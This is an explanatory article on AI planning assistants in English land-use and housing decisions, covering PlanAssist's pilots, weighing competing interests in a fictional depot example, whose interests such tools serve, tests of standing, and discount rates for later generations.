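# AI planning assistants and conflicting interests in land use and housing

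## Planning assistants and why interests in land conflict

A planning assistant is software that uses AI to gather facts, summarise views, draft assessments, or generate or rank options for a decision about land use or housing. Such decisions include whether a field, a car park or a disused depot should become homes, how many to build, how tall the buildings should be, and who gets to live in them. Councils, developers and residents all use planning assistants now.

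AI planning assistants build on two earlier kinds of tool. One is the planning support system, a computer tool that forecasts and compares the effects of plans, usually by joining maps to models. A planner might sketch a new district on screen and get an estimate of the resulting traffic or flood risk.

In participatory mapping, often called public participation geographic information systems (PPGIS), members of the public mark their values and preferences as points or areas on a digital map. A resident might mark a favourite path, a corner that feels unsafe and a spot where they would tolerate a tall building.

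### From plan to appeal

In England, each local planning authority, usually the district or city council, adopts a local plan that marks where development should go, allocates particular sites and states what developers must contribute in affordable homes and infrastructure. The law requires the authority to follow the plan when deciding planning applications unless other relevant matters justify departing from it, as the government guidance *Determining a planning application* explains. One of those matters is national policy, set out mainly in the *National Planning Policy Framework*. A rewritten version came out on 17 August 2026, and its decision-making policies took effect the same day, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system* (2026).

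The applicant submits drawings and supporting reports. Under the new framework, the applicant for a major scheme should talk to neighbours, the council and infrastructure providers earlier, so that they can try to settle problems before the formal decision period starts. (The framework is attached to South Woodham Ferrers Town Council's *Planning & Environment Committee Agenda* (2026).) The council then has 13 weeks to decide a major application and 8 weeks for most others, unless it and the applicant agree a longer period in writing. In that time it seeks any specialist advice it needs from outside bodies, and residents can comment.

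A planning officer, a professional on the council's staff, writes a report that describes the proposal, records the comments, tests the scheme against each relevant policy and recommends approval or refusal. In a routine case included in an agenda from South Woodham Ferrers Town Council, a householder in the Essex town wanted to extend a semi-detached house. The town council was concerned that it would breach a local policy against overshadowing and overbearing buildings; no neighbour responded. The officer, who worked for Chelmsford City Council, noted that the new ground floor would project about 2.8 metres beyond the house to the south and the upper floor about 0.2 metres. The officer called the projection "modest", observed that the gardens face west, and recommended approval, which the city council gave. The distances come from the drawings, but "modest" is a judgment that an assistant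 drafting the same report would have to make or copy from earlier reports.

The elected councillors on a planning committee see few applications. Officers were already deciding 96% of them before the latest reform, according to *The National Scheme of Delegation*, a briefing by the law firm Foot Anstey. That share will probably rise under the UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026), in force since 31 October. The regulations sort applications into two main lists, according to the ministry's summary in UK Parliament's *Sixth Report* (2026). Officers decide the routine ones, including house extensions and schemes of up to nine homes. Larger schemes can go to committee only if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor, usually the chief planner and the committee's chair, agree that the application meets one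 of a fixed set of criteria.

Residents can still comment, and in Maidstone, Kent, they can still speak for three minutes at the committee meeting, according to Maidstone Borough Council's *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*. Councillors and parish councils can no longer "call in" an application, which means asking for the committee to hear it. Eichler (2026) reported in *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, fears the rules could weaken local democracy and wants the government to review them a year earlier than planned.

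If a council refuses an application or misses its deadline, the applicant can appeal to a national agency, the Planning Inspectorate (Planning Inspectorate, 2026). Objectors cannot appeal; they can only ask a court to rule on whether the decision was lawful. Most applicants never need to appeal. Councils decided 68,400 applications between January and March 2026 and granted 87% of them, according to the official statistics in *Planning applications in England* (2026).

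In the United States, a city or county zoning ordinance divides land into districts and sets out in advance what an owner may build in each, including the permitted uses, height, density and distance from the boundary. A project that fits the code can usually go ahead "by right", with no hearing on its merits. Hearings arise mainly when an applicant wants something the code does not allow outright. Elected officials vote on a rezoning, which changes the rule for that land. A board hears requests for a variance, which is an exemption for hardship specific to the site, and often requests for special permits as well. Practice varies a good deal between states and cities, and some add a discretionary review of design or environmental effects. Broadly, though, Americans argue over the rule and its exceptions rather than over each substantial scheme, as the English do. Software that checks drawings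 against a code can therefore do much of the job in a US city, but less of it in England, where deciding an application soon requires weighing competing considerations.

### What weighing means in law

Under English law, a planning consideration is "material" if it is relevant to the decision, and the courts have the final say on whether it is. The decision-maker chooses how much weight to give it, and the courts intervene only if that choice is unreasonable. One committee may give a great deal of weight to the loss of evening sun in a row of gardens while another gives it very little on the same facts, and both decisions can be lawful. Weight has no unit, and committees have no legal duty to put a number on it.

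According to *Determining a planning application*, the courts have generally held that planning concerns land use in the public interest, so a fall in the value of the house next door is not a material consideration. Local opposition is not material by itself either, and needs valid planning reasons behind it. A committee should therefore give no weight to two hundred letters about house prices, but one letter that correctly identifies a drainage problem may decide the case. An assistant that reported only the number of letters for and against would give the committee a figure it could not lawfully rely on.

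Planning policy can favour one outcome before anyone weighs the interests in a particular case. Policy S4 of the new framework tells councils to approve development within settlements unless the adverse effects substantially outweigh the benefits, so it favours approval even where the harms look about equal to the benefits or somewhat larger. Dehon, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *The revised NPPF*, a commentary by barristers, say this favours approval much more strongly than the old policy did, and they expect disputes over what the new rules mean. They add that the decision-maker still decides how much weight to give national policy, and may depart from it even where its wording sounds like an order.

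### What each party wants from a site

Nearby owners often hold most of their wealth in one building that they cannot move. They want light, quiet, parking and pleasant surroundings, and they want the house to keep its value. The law disregards effects on a house's value, so an owner who worries about price has a reason to write about traffic or overlooking instead. An accurate summary of the objections may therefore be a poor guide to why people object.

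Nearby renters live with the same noise and shadow, but any change in property values goes to the landlord. Rent and the risk of having to leave matter more to them. New homes may hold rents down by adding to supply, or push them up if the development makes the street more fashionable. That alone can lead renters to disagree reasonably about a scheme.

The developer wants a margin, which is the sales income left after paying for land, construction, finance and contributions to the council. The developer also wants speed and certainty, because borrowed money costs more the longer a site stands idle. The landowner wants a high price for the land, which comes out of the developer's margin, so their interests conflict unless one company is both landowner and developer. Under national policy, the price paid for land cannot excuse a scheme that falls short of the plan's requirements, and plans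 should state the affordable housing requirement as a single figure so that buyers can allow for it in their bids.

Waiting households are people who would live in an area if it had homes for them. They want a home they can afford near work, school or family. Few of them will hear of any particular planning application, and those who do have little reason to comment because they can't be sure of getting one of the homes. The planning system does account for them in aggregate, because local plans should, with some exceptions, provide for the "objectively assessed needs" of their area for housing.

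Later generations cannot comment on today's plans, but they will inherit the buildings or the shortage of them, along with the trees, drains and climate. An earlier edition of the *National Planning Policy Framework* defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, and *The Land Use Framework for England* (2026) opens with the homes our children will live in and the nature they will receive. Neither document establishes whether someone born in 2060 would prefer a park or 200 more flats on a given site.

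### Three kinds of conflict

Some of these conflicts come from poor design. Suppose a proposed five-storey block would stand just south of a row of gardens and shade them in winter. If the architect can move it to the far side of the site, the gardens keep their sun without the developer losing any flats. The Essex house extension is a smaller example. Its upper floor is set back about 4.5 metres from the boundary with the northern neighbour and has no side-facing windows, and the officer relied on both facts in finding that the neighbour would not suffer. The framework tells councils to look for such solutions when a first proposal causes problems.

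Payment could settle other conflicts. If an extra storey would earn the developer £400,000 and the neighbours would accept it for £150,000 in total, any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off than they would be without the storey. This works only if the gain exceeds what the losers would accept, somebody can identify the losers, and money is a tolerable substitute for what they lose. The developer must also actually pay, because the neighbours don't benefit from compensation that is merely possible.

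English planning rules allow such payments only in limited cases. A council cannot require money through a condition on a planning permission. It can instead use a planning obligation, a binding legal commitment under which a developer might fund a bus route or school places, but only for harms that a condition cannot deal with. A scheme's potential to raise money for the council should not be a reason to approve it. House values are not a material consideration, so compensating a neighbour for a lower sale price plays no part in the decision.

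In the conflicts that remain, one side must lose. The same ground cannot hold both a park and a block of flats, and even with the best available layout and every workable payment, someone gets less than another choice would have given them. Households waiting for housing are often involved in these conflicts. They may gain more than anyone from a dense scheme, but they have no money to offer the owners and no organisation to make an offer for them.

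A single application usually contains all of these, and sometimes a single letter of objection does too. Telling them apart matters because if a council mistakes a bad layout for a clash of values, the parties will fight over a loss that a better layout could avoid. If it makes the opposite mistake, people will attend repeated design workshops about a loss that no design can remove.

### A fictional depot with three options

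The following site and all its numbers are fictional. There are three schemes for a former depot inside a town. Each score is the average for a group, from 0 to 100, where higher is better for that group.

| | A: 40 homes and a park | B: 120 homes | C: 260 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 owner households | 90 | 55 | 20 |
| 200 renter households | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| 400 waiting households | 15 | 45 | 85 |
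| Developer's margin | 4% | 14% | 20% |

All three schemes exceed nine homes, so the elected committee could hear any of them if the nominated officer and councillor agreed. At a margin of 4%, a developer might decline to build A, and permission for it would then produce neither the homes nor the park.

An option is Pareto-efficient if switching to any other option on the list would make at least one group worse off. With three options, there are six switches to check. The developer counts as a group here, with its margin used in place of a score.

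| Swap | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | renters 5, waiting households 30, margin 10 | owners 35 |
| A to C | waiting households 70, margin 16 | owners 70, renters 10 |
| B to A | owners 35 | renters 5, waiting households 30, margin 10 |
| B to C | waiting households 40, margin 6 | owners 35, renters 15 |
| C to A | owners 70, renters 10 | waiting households 70, margin 16 |
| C to B | owners 35, renters 15 | waiting households 40, margin 6 |

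For example, switching from C to A raises the owners' average from 20 to 90, but lowers the waiting households' average from 85 to 15 and the margin from 20% to 4%.

Every swap between the options makes at least one party worse off, so all three are Pareto-efficient and none is best for everybody. This is also true of individual households. If a group's average falls, at least one household in it must be worse off, so no swap could leave all 900 households and the developer at least as well off as before.

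The test compares each group only with itself, so nobody has to decide whether an owner's 90 means the same as a waiting household's 85. This makes the result hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out A, B or C. Choosing among them requires another rule about how much weight to give each group's gains and losses.

The result also depends on which options are compared. Suppose an architect found a new layout for 120 homes that scored 60 with owners and 70 with renters, without changing the waiting households' score of 45 or the 14% margin. B would no longer be efficient, because the new layout would be better for two groups and worse for none. The conflict between B's supporters and critics would then have been partly due to its layout. A and C would still be efficient, since owners would still do better under A, and waiting households under C.

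The result depends just as much on which groups the council counts. If it counts only the 500 households who already live nearby, C is ruled out, because owners and renters both score higher under A and under B. C remains an option only because the council also counts the waiting households and the developer's margin.

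## Deciding whom the assistant serves and what it may decide

Before a council buys or builds a planning assistant, it has to settle how much of a decision the software may make and whose interests the software should serve when the parties disagree. Both choices can change who wins and loses. They are easier to make honestly before anyone has seen the software's output on a live case.

### Seven roles, from finding facts to deciding

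The table lists seven roles, starting with the one that leaves most to the officer or committee. The examples come from the fictional depot.

| Role | What the assistant might produce |
|---|---|
| Retrieve facts | The site's planning history, protected trees and flood records |
| Check rules | A list of the policies that each scheme meets or breaches |
| Summarise views | An account of what owners, renters and others wrote |
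| Draft an assessment | A report that calls the loss of light under option C "serious" or "acceptable" |
| Recommend | Advice to approve B, subject to conditions |
| Generate plans | A fourth layout that nobody had drawn |
| Decide | The permission or refusal itself |

Even retrieving facts involves choosing which facts to retrieve. English councils can use Extract, a government tool that turns old planning documents, including scanned maps and handwritten notes, into searchable data. It opened to every council in England on 4 June 2026 and takes about two minutes to pull the key information from a document, according to *Building better planning*. The housing ministry's *Extract is here* (MHCLG, 2026) reports that within weeks 50 authorities were using it and had processed more than 1,000 documents, mostly tree preservation orders. The government expects it to save an average council about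 255 hours of work, roughly half the time the job takes by hand.

The press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) lists the first national datasets that the government plans to publish with Extract's help: tree preservation orders, conservation areas and Article 4 directions, which withdraw some of an owner's usual rights to alter a building without applying for permission. Officers need these constantly, so they are a sensible place to start. But all three record reasons to restrict building, and none records overcrowded flats or the length of a housing waiting list. An assistant that draws on these datasets alone will find arguments against a scheme more easily than arguments for it.

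Some planning rules can be checked by measurement, such as whether a wall stands two metres from the boundary. Others use words like "overbearing", and someone has to decide what they mean on a particular street. A database can show that a house lies in a conservation area, but *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (Urbanist Architecture, 2026) points out that a person needs to assess whether an extension would preserve the area's character.

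Summarising views means choosing which comments to group together, which to leave out and what to put first. Automating this work is very tempting because a consultation on a local plan can bring in thousands of responses, which can take a planning team weeks to read and sort (MHCLG, *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans*, 2026). Several councils have since piloted a tool called PlanAI on such responses and found it most useful when their data was well structured and professional staff oversaw the tool (MHCLG, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026).

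Anyone drafting an assessment has to say how large each harm and benefit is, usually with an adjective. MHCLG's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026) describes Leeds City Council's pilot of Xylo Core, which drafts sections of the officer's report for the officer to approve before using them. A recommendation goes further than an assessment because it weighs the harms against the benefits and states which prevail.

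Generating plans comes late in the table because it determines which options everyone else can choose from. A layout generator needs a target, such as the most homes or the most winter sun, and whoever sets it has already favoured someone. If the depot's architects had asked only for designs with a margin above 10%, the option with the park would never have reached the committee.

Software that makes decisions must have all these judgments built in beforehand. That can work where the rule leaves nothing to weigh, as when a US project plainly meets the zoning code, but it works badly where the law calls for someone to weigh the particular case.

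### PlanAssist

PlanAssist already performs the first five roles. It handles householder applications, which are requests to extend or alter a single home and make up nearly 70% of planning applications in England. It was called Augmented Planning Decisions until autumn 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran the purchase for the housing ministry and advertised the contract in November 2025 in *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025). Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty won the £8.2 million contract in February 2026.

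Accounts from its builders, Maltby and Leow (2026), in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*, and Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, together with a news report, Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, suggest that it works through an application roughly as follows:

1. It reads the forms, drawings and photographs and checks that the applicant has supplied everything required.
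2. It looks up constraints on the site, such as listed status or protected trees, and earlier decisions on the property.
3. It compares the proposal with national and local policies and gives a finding on each, with a citation that the officer can open.
4. It summarises the comments from neighbours and from the bodies the council has consulted.
5. It drafts the officer's report, including reasons and proposed conditions, and recommends that the council accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it.

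The officer reviews the draft, edits it and may overrule the recommendation. The software records each step so the officer can trace a finding to its source.

Trials began in early May 2026 in the London boroughs of Barnet and Camden and in Dorset, a largely rural county. The ministry picked volunteers with different planning conditions and computer systems to test whether the prototype could handle them all. Larter and Thacker's later post, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026), put the reduction in assessment time at "up to 58%". According to Urbanist Architecture, the government reported a 58% cut in time spent on key planning tasks, while Google described a fall in the average officer time spent on assessment. It is unclear from these accounts whether 58% is the typical or the best result.

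On any reading, the 58% figure measures officers' working time. If an assessment used to take five hours, a 58% cut would leave just over two, but the applicant would still have to wait for the 21-day public consultation and perhaps a site visit. The ministry separately aims to cut the whole process from eight weeks to four. Neither figure measures whether officers made better or different decisions.

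In October 2026 the government added 12 authorities, including Bristol, Newcastle, Cumberland and Westminster, to the original three. They will join in three groups during a 12-month phase that uses live applications. The government intends to offer PlanAssist to every English council by the end of 2027, subject to further tests. Councils will be free not to use it.

None of this covers a site like the depot. DSIT foresaw extending the tool from house extensions to advertisements, changes of use and work on listed buildings, all of which fall outside the official categories of major and minor development. Good results on loft conversions would be weak evidence of how the same software would handle an application for 260 homes.

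### Does the balancing stay with the officer?

MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (June 2026) described the tool's work as administrative and said that the balancing of competing considerations "remains with the officer, and that will not change". Seven months earlier, DSIT's notice to bidders had described a broader role. It listed "planning balance evaluation" and "decision reasoning" among the tasks the tool should help officers with, and asked for "reasoned, verifiable recommendations".

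Recommending a decision on a planning application requires weighing the competing interests. Suppose an extension would give a family another bedroom but take an hour of evening sun from the neighbour. A model can estimate the lost sun, but to recommend approval it must either treat that loss as less important than the bedroom or find that the scheme satisfies the policy on neighbours' living conditions, which amounts to judging the loss acceptable. An officer who signs the report adopts that judgment. The ministry's statement is therefore right about legal authority, since only a person can grant permission, but wrong about the first attempt at weighing the interests, because the software makes it.

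Junior planning officers have always written reports for senior ones, and committees vote on reports that no councillor wrote, yet we don't usually conclude that the report's author took the decision. PlanAssist's drafts are comparable up to a point, but a junior officer can stand in the neighbour's garden, and colleagues learn over the years which drafters are strict about overlooking and which are relaxed. PlanAssist could end up drafting for more than 300 councils. If it tends to call lost light "modest", the same tendency will affect all their reports, and comparing one council's reports with another's will not reveal it. Officers may also defer to a draft too readily, which trials can measure.

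A draft can do little harm when an extension breaches no policy and nobody loses anything noticeable, because there is hardly anything to balance. The depot is close to the opposite case. Two drafts on option C could both report that owners score 20 and waiting households 85, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether the need for homes outweighs the harm. An officer can correct a wrong figure in either draft by checking it, but checking cannot show which conclusion to prefer.

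The software's record of its own steps helps the officer find wrong citations and missed documents, but it is less useful for checking judgments. From a log entry showing that the draft gave the neighbour's sunlight "limited weight", the officer can see that the software made a judgment, but not whether the council would have made the same one.

The promise is even harder to keep when decisions must be fast. The tender set a long-term aim of "near-instant decisions" for straightforward applications. By June the ministry was describing near-instant *processing* instead, and said a human officer would always take part. According to Larter and Thacker, officers review every line the tool generates. Nobody can do that near-instantly, so the government will eventually have to give up some of the speed or some of the review.

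Existing law also does not clearly identify who is at fault if a planning officer relies on AI-drafted work that contains an error. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) gives the example of a viability appraisal, the document that tests whether a scheme can make enough money to go ahead.

A council that wants its officers to do the balancing can ask for a tool that stops before that step. The assistant could list each effect beside the relevant policy and require the officer to enter a weight for it before drafting any conclusion. Or it could draft the best lawful cases for approval and for refusal. Either design would probably save less time than a finished recommendation, which may be why suppliers don't promote it first.

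### What planners would keep for themselves

When the government announced Extract in June 2025, the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the planners' professional body, responded that AI tools must not replace planners' "local discretion, expertise, and judgement" (*AI tool for planning must support, not replace planners’ discretion*). This position leaves open which tasks involve judgment.

Raymond, Nummi and colleagues (2025), in *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*, put a version of this question to planners in Finland. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey separately, see the pooled results and then discuss them. They sent invitations to all 53 municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants, and 34 planners from 16 of them replied in April and May 2024. Thirteen then joined an online discussion.

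Of the respondents, 97% agreed that AI could help planners analyse what the public had told them. Only about half agreed that it could help local decision-makers reach informed decisions on land-use plans; a third were neutral and 15% disagreed. In response to an open-ended question about inappropriate uses, some named making decisions, economic optimisation, setting priorities by classifying the population, and generating text for plan reports.

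Between 26% and 50% of respondents suggested drafting content for plan documents as a promising use, but between 1% and 25% called generating text for plan reports inappropriate. This small part of the profession had not agreed on whether drafting is clerical work or requires judgment.

The study cannot show how many planners would refuse to delegate a given task. The researchers coded open-ended answers, so a planner who did not mention automated decisions may still have opposed them. More than three-quarters of the respondents had never used AI in participatory planning, and all of them answered two years before PlanAssist's first trial. The same survey could produce quite different results today. The study is most useful as a list of tasks for a council to discuss with its own officers before it signs a contract.

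Elected politicians are looking at the question in London, where five of the 15 PlanAssist councils are. The Planning and Regeneration Committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, opened an inquiry called *How is AI being used in planning in London?* In November 2026 the committee announced in *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* that it would continue the inquiry.

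### The council and its adopted plan

The most obvious answer is that the assistant serves the authority that uses it. The council has the legal power to decide, voters can remove its councillors, and the local plan is a published standard that the council consulted on before adopting. Anyone can then test the assistant by checking whether its drafts follow the plan.

A council represents some affected parties much better than others. Owners and renters near the depot can vote in its elections, but waiting households who live in another district cannot. A tool that faithfully serves the council could therefore repeat this bias in representation.

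PlanAssist may serve the ministry as well as the council. The ministry is paying for it, and the invitation to tender, *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* (Hall, 2025), gives alignment with the government's "housing delivery goals" as one of its purposes. A council elected to protect residents' gardens might want to know how those goals have shaped the drafts. DSIT also named the Planning Inspectorate as a possible user, so an applicant who appealed against a refusal could face the same software's reasoning again.

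Defenders of this answer can reply that the law already accounts for the missing voters by generally requiring local plans to meet housing needs, so an assistant that applies the plan properly does count waiting households. If the plan still treats them badly, the remedy is to change the plan or the law. Software that corrected the council on its own initiative would be overriding an elected body without a mandate. The reply is strong where the plan is recent and specific, but weaker where it is old or vague, because the assistant must then fill the gaps from another source.

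### The public at large

A council could instead instruct the assistant to serve the public interest, which includes the interests of people who cannot vote locally and, in principle, people not yet born.

But telling an assistant to serve the public gives it very little guidance. The depot's owners, renters and waiting households are all members of the public, so the assistant needs a rule for adding up or ranking their claims. If the council has not chosen that rule, the software's developer has, perhaps without noticing.

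The idea is still useful as a limit. It excludes purely private reasons, such as the price of the house next door, and it gives the assistant grounds to mention an affected group that sent in no comments. A council could adopt it for those purposes without expecting it to settle whether a site should become a park or 260 homes.

### An assistant for each party

In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965), the American planner Paul Davidoff argued that no one can prescribe the right course from a position free of values. City agencies at the time usually produced one plan and presented it as the technical answer. Davidoff thought planners should instead argue openly for a client, as lawyers do, and that neighbourhood associations, business groups and protest movements should put forward their own plans. The public would then see real alternatives, the official agency would have to defend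 its choices, and critics would have to propose something better instead of merely objecting.

Applicants have long been able to hire consultants while most residents could not, but Duck notes that AI has narrowed the gap. For £45, a service called Objector will write a policy-based objection and a speech for the planning committee. Developers use similar software to draft planning statements, so both sides of many disputes now have some help from AI. However, the resulting volume of AI-written objections also creates problems.

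An advocate needs a client, and households waiting for housing seldom know that a particular application exists. Giving every organised party a better advocate could leave these households further behind. The political scientist Frances Fox Piven raised a different worry in 1970, that advocacy planning could draw poor communities into technical procedures and away from protest, where they had more power.

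A council could answer the first objection by paying for an assistant that argues for waiting households, much as a court appoints a lawyer for someone who has none. Somebody would have to write its instructions, since the households have not chosen it, but the committee would at least receive a usable case for the homes. Piven's worry is harder to answer, and cheaper software does not obviously weaken it. Even if every side had an advocate, the committee would still need help comparing their submissions, so providing advocates would not settle how the council's own assistant should behave.

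### Fair treatment of claims

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offer a more general answer in *A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims* (2025). Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the right goals or values, and they argue that the system should follow principles that come out of a fair process. They say its conduct must be justified to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable, so no one group's values can supply the justification. They argue that two common standards, following the user's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, skip this need for justification and give too little guidance where several parties are involved.

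For a planning assistant, this shifts attention from the officer using it to everyone with a claim on the site. An owner who loses light and a household that stays on the waiting list are both owed an explanation of how the tool handled their interests, in terms each could accept without sharing the other's priorities. An assistant that described renters' concerns less fully than owners' would fail this test, even if it pleased every officer.

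A sceptic will answer that people disagree about fair processes as much as about buildings. Owners may think it fair for existing residents to have more say, while households waiting for homes may think the opposite. England also already settles such disputes through elections, local plans and committees. If the assistant simply follows the results, applying the theory seems no different from serving the council.

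Gabriel and Keeling's argument is useful where the council's instructions don't cover a question. No local plan specifies how long a summary of renters' comments should be, or whether a report should mention people who did not write in. The assistant still needs rules for these matters, and people on different sides can often agree on them before they know which scheme is at issue. Agreeing on these rules will not settle the choice between A, B and C, and the argument does not require it to.

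A council can combine these answers as long as it writes down which one governs which task. Suppose the council with the depot instructs its assistant to apply the adopted plan and to describe the effects on every affected group with equal care, whether or not anyone from that group has commented. The developer and the residents may use their own assistants. The council's assistant may retrieve, check, summarise and draft, but it may not set a weight or recommend an option unless councillors have supplied a rule for doing so. Someone must also give it a list of the affected groups before it can describe the effects on each with equal care.

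## Listing everyone affected, including people who do not live there yet

A list of affected parties can determine who gets a letter, a speaking slot or a vote, and it can also determine whose gains and losses appear in the assessment. A planning assistant mainly needs the list for the second purpose, so it should include many more people than the council expects to hear from. A child who lives beside the depot will not vote or write to the council, but a good report would still mention that a scheme cuts off the child's safe route to school.

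### Drawing up the list

The safer way to list everyone affected is to start with what each option would change, such as light, noise, traffic, rents, school places, drainage, and the number and price of homes. The next step is to ask who would notice each change, how many of them there are and where they live now. A council that starts with its contact list from earlier consultations is likely to miss people it doesn't already know about.

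Leaving the depot empty would also affect the 400 waiting households, who would stay in whatever homes they have now. An assessment that treats the empty site as a neutral starting point will leave out this effect.

The assistant should split a group when a plan affects its members differently. Owners just north of a tall block might lose their winter sun, while owners two streets away lose only some parking, and an average for all owners would hide the difference. Groups also overlap. A renter near the depot may be on the council's housing register, and an owner's adult daughter may be looking for a flat of her own. The assistant should record both interests but count each household only once in the total.

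The list needs a cut-off, because 260 new homes might shift rents across the whole town by a few pence. A council could ignore any effect below a certain size per household, but a tiny loss to 50,000 people can add up to more than a serious loss to ten. Choosing the cut-off is therefore a value judgment, and the assistant should record which parties it dropped and why.

### Four tests of standing

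Standing is a recognised claim to take part in a decision or to have one's interests counted in it. Four common tests for standing give very different lists of people for the depot.

| Test | Whom it includes | Who falls out |
|---|---|---|
| Living within a set distance | Nearby owners and renters | Almost all waiting households; landlords who live elsewhere |
| Owning property nearby | Owners, including absent landlords | All 200 renter households; waiting households |
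| Being a local voter | Most adult residents of the district | Children, many foreign nationals, waiting households from other districts |
| Being affected at all | Everyone above, and later generations | Nobody in principle |

Distance is the easiest test to automate, since mapping software can draw a 200-metre circle and list every address inside it. The test is reasonable for noise and shadow, which fade with distance. But the benefit of a new home goes to whoever moves in, and that household may now live ten miles away. A circle around a housing site therefore includes most of the people who stand to lose but few of those who stand to gain.

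In the United States, who gets notice of a planning hearing often depends on both property ownership and distance from the site. California law, for example, requires cities to notify the owners of property within 300 feet of the site about many planning hearings. Owners are easy to find through tax records and have a lot of money at stake, but tenants who live on the street may not get a letter even when their landlord, who may never have visited, does.

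The voter test brings renters back in and matches the way councils get their authority, but it is a poor measure of how much each person stands to gain or lose. A voter at the far end of the district has the same standing as the depot's next-door neighbour, and if the district boundary runs along the depot's fence, the household across the road has no standing.

Political theorists call the broadest test the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that it includes far more people than its supporters expect. Nobody can say who is affected until they know what the decision will be, and the decision depends partly on who makes it. Goodin concluded that a consistent version would include everyone any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everyone.

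That is a serious difficulty for elections but a smaller one for an assessment, because nobody has to ballot everyone on the list. A council can use distance to decide where to send letters and the electoral roll to decide who can vote for councillors, and still tell the assistant to count anyone a scheme noticeably affects. Problems arise when software built to send the letters also supplies the list for the assessment.

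### Should residents count for more?

Once waiting households are on the list, the council has to decide whether a gain to one of them matters as much as an equal gain to a resident.

One argument for weighing the interests of residents and non-residents equally is that a family of four living in one room gains about the same from a flat whether that room is across the road or in the next town. Another is that past planning decisions helped determine who counts as a resident. If a town refused flats for thirty years, many households who would have lived there now live somewhere else. Giving them less weight for that reason would let the earlier refusals justify the next one.

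Defenders of priority for residents first cite attachment, because people build friendships, routines and care for relatives around a place, and these are hard to move. In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), the political philosopher Anna Stilz bases a right to remain in a territory on the plans people have built around living there. This is a strong argument against removing people, but none of the depot schemes removes an owner. Renters could have to leave if rents rose, so the argument applies more to them than to the owners, who usually make it. Some waiting households are also attached to the town because they grew up or work there.

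An owner may also have a claim because they relied on the surroundings staying much the same, for example when they paid extra for a house or turned down a job elsewhere. How much weight this deserves depends on what the local plan said at the time. If the plan protected the depot as open land, the owner has a real grievance. If it had already allocated the site for housing, the owner had fair warning, and the developer and waiting households could say that they relied on the plan too. An assistant can help by showing the date of the allocation beside the dates when people bought.

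The argument from democratic membership is the hardest to answer. Residents elect the council, pay its taxes and will live with the results, and it is fair to wonder what local government is for if it must treat everyone in the country alike. One reply is that the right to decide is different from a right to give one's own interests extra weight. Jurors come from the local area, but a verdict should not favour their interests. Parliament also gave councils their planning powers and told them to plan for housing need, and households waiting for homes are part of the national electorate.

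Someone who defends putting current residents first can answer that a council is more like a club than a jury, and that a club properly looks after its members first. That seems right for parks and libraries, which residents fund and use, but wrong for planning permission, which controls whether other people can live in the town at all.

The council also risks counting owners' attachment to the street twice if it gives them extra weight because of it. Their low score of 20 for option C may already include that attachment and the plans they made around the street.

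A sensible default is therefore to give equal effects equal weight, and to count reliance and attachment as effects in their own right. Councillors can give residents more weight, but they should publish that weight as a number because it can change which scheme ranks first.

### Later generations and the discount rate

People who are not yet born need separate treatment, because nobody can survey them and forecasts of their lives are uncertain. Economists also usually shrink benefits that arrive far in the future before adding them up. This is called discounting. To find the present value of a benefit, one divides it by (1 + *r*) once for every year of waiting, where *r* is the annual discount rate:

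present value = benefit / (1 + *r*)^years

Suppose a benefit will be worth £1 million in 60 years, with inflation already removed. Discounted at 3.5% a year, it is worth about £127,000 today, which is £1 million divided by 1.035 to the power of 60 (about 7.88). At 1.5% the divisor is only 2.44, so the same benefit is worth about £409,000 today.

The UK Treasury announced this September that it would cut the discount rate for appraising public spending from 3.5% to 3%, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and the chancellor confirmed the cut in the October Budget, as the University of York (2026) reported. The new figure is a headline rate, and official rates have long been lower for distant years to allow for uncertainty about the future, so the flat-rate sum gives a lower figure than the Treasury's method.

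| Discount rate | Value today of £1 million in 60 years |
|---|---|
| 3.5% throughout | £127,000 |
| 3.5% for 30 years, then 3% (official schedule before the change) | £147,000 |
| 3% throughout (new headline rate) | £170,000 |
| 3% for 30 years, then 2.5% (recommended by the independent review) | £196,000 |
| 1.5% throughout | £409,000 |

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued in February, breaks the old 3.5% discount rate into three parts. Two percentage points reflected the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will benefit them less. One point allowed for catastrophes and other broad risks that could disrupt any project. The last half point was pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later.

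That half point is the most controversial part. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, found it ethically indefensible for projects that permanently transfer a lot of wealth from future people to present ones. The February guidance therefore required analysts to rerun any appraisal longer than 50 years without the half point. Removing this allowance for impatience raises the present value of the £1 million benefit from about £147,000 to £192,000.

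The review that led to the new rate, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), instead kept the half point but lowered expected growth in consumption from 2% to 1.5% a year. It also assumed that extra money loses its value to people somewhat faster as they get richer, and subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters. This gave 1.875%, which it rounded up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields and other evidence. It then added 1% for the risk that benefits fall short when the economy does badly, for a total of 3%.

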